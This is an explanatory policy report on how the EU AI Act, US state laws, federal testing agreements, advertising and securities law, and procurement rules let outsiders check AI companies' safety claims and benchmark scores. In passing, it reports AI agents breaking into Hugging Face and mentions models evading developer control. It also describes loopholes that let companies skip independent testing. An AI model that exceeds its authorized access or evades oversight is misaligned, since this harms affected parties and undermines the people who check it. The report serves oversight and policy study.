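Nearly every close look inside an AI company so far has depended on the company's consent. Anthropic could turn down the UK's AI Security Institute because no law required it to accept. Legislators can change this by requiring companies to disclose their evidence or by punishing false claims. The EU and several US states now do some of both. But most of the evidence goes to regulators, not the public, and the new laws mainly concern safety. A company that publishes a misleading coding score is more likely to break much older rules on advertising and fraud.

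### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It adds duties for the most capable ones, which it describes as posing "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. It only has to share these documents on request, with national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Businesses that build products on the model get separate documents about its abilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's template for that summary, providers list the main websites they collected text from but not individual documents, so the summary will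 rarely show whether the data contained a particular benchmark's answers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Neither article requires a company to publish a benchmark score.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's enforcement powers as escalating steps. The office can start by requesting documents, and the European Commission's *Article 91* lets it ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if there may be a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access through an API "or further appropriate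 technical means and tools, including source code." The office can also require a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

On paper, this could give the AI Office the same model, test and setup that the company used. The office has much less freedom to publish what it learns, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that companies hand over. A customer might therefore never learn that the office had checked a claim, or what it found.

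The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act has no similar penalty for putting the same misleading information in a launch post.

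### The Code of Practice on outside testing

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. Most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta declined to in 2025. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the law.

Companies that sign the Code commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to their own staff. The evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with other technical access where appropriate. They should also get enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. That is much longer than the few days some of OpenAI's testers reportedly got in 2025.

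The company also may not store or analyze an evaluator's prompts or the model's answers without the evaluator's express permission. The evaluator still can't check whether the company keeps this promise, which is the problem secure enclaves are meant to solve. But a company that broke it would have to answer to the AI Office, not only to a small nonprofit.

The Code also deals with the confusion over versions. Its glossary, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, generally counts the most advanced versions of a model, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A company in Anthropic's position couldn't justify assessing only Fable by saying that fewer people use Mythos.

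Under one of the two exemptions from outside testing, a company can skip it if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can test leading models, so companies may be able to use this exemption fairly often.

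A company can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If the benchmarks are saturated, a much more capable model may score the same as the old one. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and no known differences between the models that would materially increase the risk, but the company makes this comparison itself.

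The definition of independence leaves some room for argument too. An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. A fee may or may not create financial dependence. A large consulting firm could lose one AI client without much trouble, but a ten-person evaluator would probably have to close if it lost its only contract.

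The public gets far less information than the AI Office. A company publishes a summary of its safety report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but a company can show this by giving the AI Office the data, code and methods in confidence. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to repeat a test that qualifies as reproducible under the Code.

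### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. The EU delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

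In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where these aren't sufficient. One advantage is that a company may explain more to an engineer at the AI Office than its lawyers would put in a formal reply. But outsiders can't see these discussions or tell whether the company's answers were adequate.

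The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. There's no public sign yet that it has fined a provider or forced one to give access to a model.

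The office may not have enough people to do much testing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, while McNeil (2026) describes a new team of 38. Either team would be small for examining every leading model in detail, though the office can bring in outside experts and doesn't have to repeat every test. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reports that the office is expected to start with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security.

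Models that companies use only internally are a harder problem. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. That would help, but the office may have trouble demanding information about a model if the company can argue that the Act doesn't cover it yet.

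The talks over Anthropic's restricted models took longer than the Code's testing period. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September after five months of negotiations and was also testing GPT-6 Astra. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The Financial Times had reported in June that ENISA was getting access, but that may have referred to an invitation. The Commission's new powers may have strengthened its position in the last month of the talks, but ENISA seems to have got the model by agreement rather than by order.

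### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part.

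The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. These summaries cover some of the cases that the EU's definition leaves uncertain. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

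SB 53 doesn't require anyone to use an outside evaluator. A company could lawfully report that it didn't use one, although this might be embarrassing if its competitors reported that they did. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the final law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

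The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several routes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

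California's attorney general would have a strong case against a company that announced its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons when its own tests showed otherwise. The case would be much weaker if the tests had found no problem because they were too easy, since the company could say it reasonably believed the results.

Anthropic's published estimate that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two would also be hard to challenge. A private estimate just below two would be technically consistent with it, and the attorney general would have to show that leaving out the uncertainty misled readers about a catastrophic risk in a way that mattered. A false score on a coding test wouldn't normally fall under this ban.

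Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and the damage to the company's reputation would probably cost it more, but the EU's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report on new models, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee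 the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because detailed rules would quickly fall behind the technology. This is a good argument against writing a list of benchmarks into a statute, since many of them would saturate before legislators could amend it. It is less persuasive against requiring companies to publish the setup behind any results they choose to report.

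*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. So far, SB 53 does more to give companies that freedom than to help government verify what they say. Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, though some have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

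### Testing by agreement in Washington

No general US federal law requires AI companies to submit models for testing. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its tests of closed models depend on the companies' cooperation, and a company that refuses faces no penalty under these agreements.

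The public sees only what the government decides to release, within the limits of each agreement. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by one on OpenAI's o1. The government doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models. In 2025, the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek after downloading the weights and running the models itself.

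The administration also has an AI security framework, which it has declined to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of tests for hacking or weapons abilities could help a developer prepare a model to pass them. But the government could publish which kinds of models the framework covers, who decides whether a model passes, and what happens if it doesn't. Without those details, customers can learn very little from a company's statement that its model went through federal testing.

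The government has other ways to control a model, such as the export controls that made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable in June 2026. But restricting a model doesn't produce public evidence about whether the company's claims were true.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he proposes would require leading developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a developer whose new model was much stronger than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

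The waiting period would give outsiders more time than the Code's 20 business days, though still not enough for every evaluation. METR, for example, published its verdict on Anthropic's July models after 112 days. Compulsory testing would also stop a company from choosing its own evaluators, provided the law gave that choice to someone else.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than startups can, and Anthropic already works with METR, so a requirement to admit evaluators would change less for it than for some rivals. Anthropic would also probably have a lot of influence over technical standards, because few people outside the leading companies know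 enough to write them.

However, the plan's most burdensome parts would fall on Anthropic itself. A company that has to wait up to three months before using its best model for research gives competitors time to catch up. Sacks's objection would be strongest if the rules also applied to small developers, or if the leading companies chose the evaluators. A revenue threshold like California's and an evaluator chosen by the government would answer much of it. These details matter more than Amodei's motives, and legislators can change them.

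### Advertisers need evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prohibits deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, it established that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of better evidence. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company needs at least the tests it describes.

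A company that makes a claim before it has evidence has therefore broken the rule, even if the claim turns out to be true. This puts the burden of gathering evidence on the company, as outsiders would like. The FTC can also demand a company's internal documents, so it doesn't have to rely on the system card.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI company in April 2025, when it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content, hardly better than a coin toss.

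According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. A detector that worked well on academic papers could still fail on ordinary web pages, which is a problem of external validity. The case shows that regulators can treat a claim as deceptive because it relies on the wrong kind of test.

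The final order, from August 2025, prohibits Workado from advertising its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and notify customers. The order included no fine, but violating it could lead to large penalties. For a first offense, the practical risk is mostly bad publicity and years of reporting to the FTC.

Investors have separate protection. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. While listed on Nasdaq, Presto had told investors that its AI system for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order takers, but most orders needed human help. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine.

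Fraud rules also cover shares sold privately, so an AI company can't avoid them by staying private. Investors who sue over a false statement generally have to show that it would matter to a reasonable investor, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused them a loss. In class actions, they usually can't get the company's internal documents until a judge lets the case proceed, so they need good evidence that the statement was false before they can ask for the records that would prove it.

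### Could a launch score break these rules?

A benchmark score on a launch page could fall under the advertising rule because it is a specific factual claim, the company makes it to sell a product, and buyers use it to compare models. The SEC's rules could also apply if the score helped persuade people to buy shares. Neither regulator appears to have brought such a case against a leading AI developer, so it is uncertain how courts would treat the details.

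OpenAI could easily defend its 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize ran the test and published the result. A critic could argue that OpenAI misled buyers by leaving out the 62.7% from the other harness, but OpenAI would reply that advertisers don't have to list every result and that customers can preserve the model's reasoning too. The FTC would consider the page's overall impression on a reasonable buyer, and a business customer reading a table of benchmark results probably knows that setups differ.

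The claim "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably safe for a different reason, which is that the law usually treats vague boasts as puffery that reasonable people don't take literally. A company therefore takes less legal risk by claiming to have the most intelligent model in the world than by claiming 84% on a coding test. "Aligned" is a little riskier when it appears next to a specific result, such as the 0% rate of going beyond an authorized target, because a customer could take the number as a reason to delegate sensitive work.

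Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick is the better test case, because it advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a version people couldn't download. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta did disclose that the score came from an experimental chat version, which would help its defense, but a small-print disclosure doesn't always correct a misleading headline. The FTC would have to show that the difference mattered to people choosing a model. It wouldn't matter that the download was free, since Meta offered it in the course of business.

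A regulator would have more trouble challenging a lead that could be ordinary noise. Suppose a company advertises a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks and a rival advertises 79.5%. The company can truthfully say its model scored higher, but the 1.4-point lead is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it is weak evidence that the model is better. The FTC could in principle object to a claim that the model is better, but it has limited staff and is unlikely to pursue a gap this small.

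Competitors may be more willing to act. US law lets companies sue rivals over false advertising, and AI companies have the computing power and expertise to rerun a test. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, though state consumer laws may help them. The EU has similar rules for consumer advertising, which let a court or regulator require traders to provide evidence for factual claims.

### Buyers can write their own terms

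A large customer such as the US government can refuse to sign a contract until the company provides evidence, without waiting for a regulator. A 2025 White House budget office memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI (roughly, AI that can affect people's rights or safety) before using it. If an agency can't inspect the model, it can send requests and examine the answers. Under a later memo, M-26-04, agencies buying language models must obtain basic documents, such as a model or system card, and a way to report problems.

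These rules give agencies a reason to test a model on their own work. Suppose a vendor promises that its system classifies 95% of an agency's letters correctly. The agency tries the system on 200 letters, and it gets 180 right, or 90%. If the promise were true, a score that low or lower would occur about 0.3% of the time. The agency can reject the system without knowing the vendor's benchmark, harness or training data.

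Private companies can negotiate the same kind of test. A useful contract would name the exact checkpoint, require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or its safeguards, and let the customer leave if accuracy fell below an agreed level. It should also let the customer publish the test results, although many vendors would resist that. A small business paying a monthly subscription usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

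Government guidance can make these contracts easier to write. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, but a contract can require a vendor to follow it, and a regulator could use it to judge whether a company's evidence was reasonable. Following the guidance seems like one of the easiest improvements available, because companies already run the tests and would mainly have to describe them better.

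No regime checks every kind of claim. For example, if any rules applied to a dispute over how much of a discovery an AI made by itself, they would mostly be the general ones on advertising and investor fraud. The table shows who can check what as of December 2026.

| Regime | What a regulator can check | What a customer can check | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety claims and the tests behind them, with access to the model if necessary | Stated abilities and limits, if the customer builds products on the model | Training-data summaries and, in some cases, shortened safety reports |
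| California's SB 53 | Claims about catastrophic risk, including some risks from internal use | The same as the public | Published risk results and how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Claims about catastrophic risk, and reports of safety incidents | The same as the public | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| US federal testing agreements | Abilities and safeguards that the company agrees to have tested | Only what the government or company publishes | Only what the government or company publishes |
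| US advertising law | Specific claims to buyers, including benchmark scores | Little directly, although competitors can sue | The evidence described in public complaints and orders |
| US securities law | Claims that matter to investors | Nothing as a customer; investors may get records if their lawsuit proceeds | Court filings and published orders |
| Procurement contracts | Performance on an agency's own tasks, when the government is the buyer | Performance on its own tasks, if it can negotiate a test | Results that the buyer is free to publish and chooses to |
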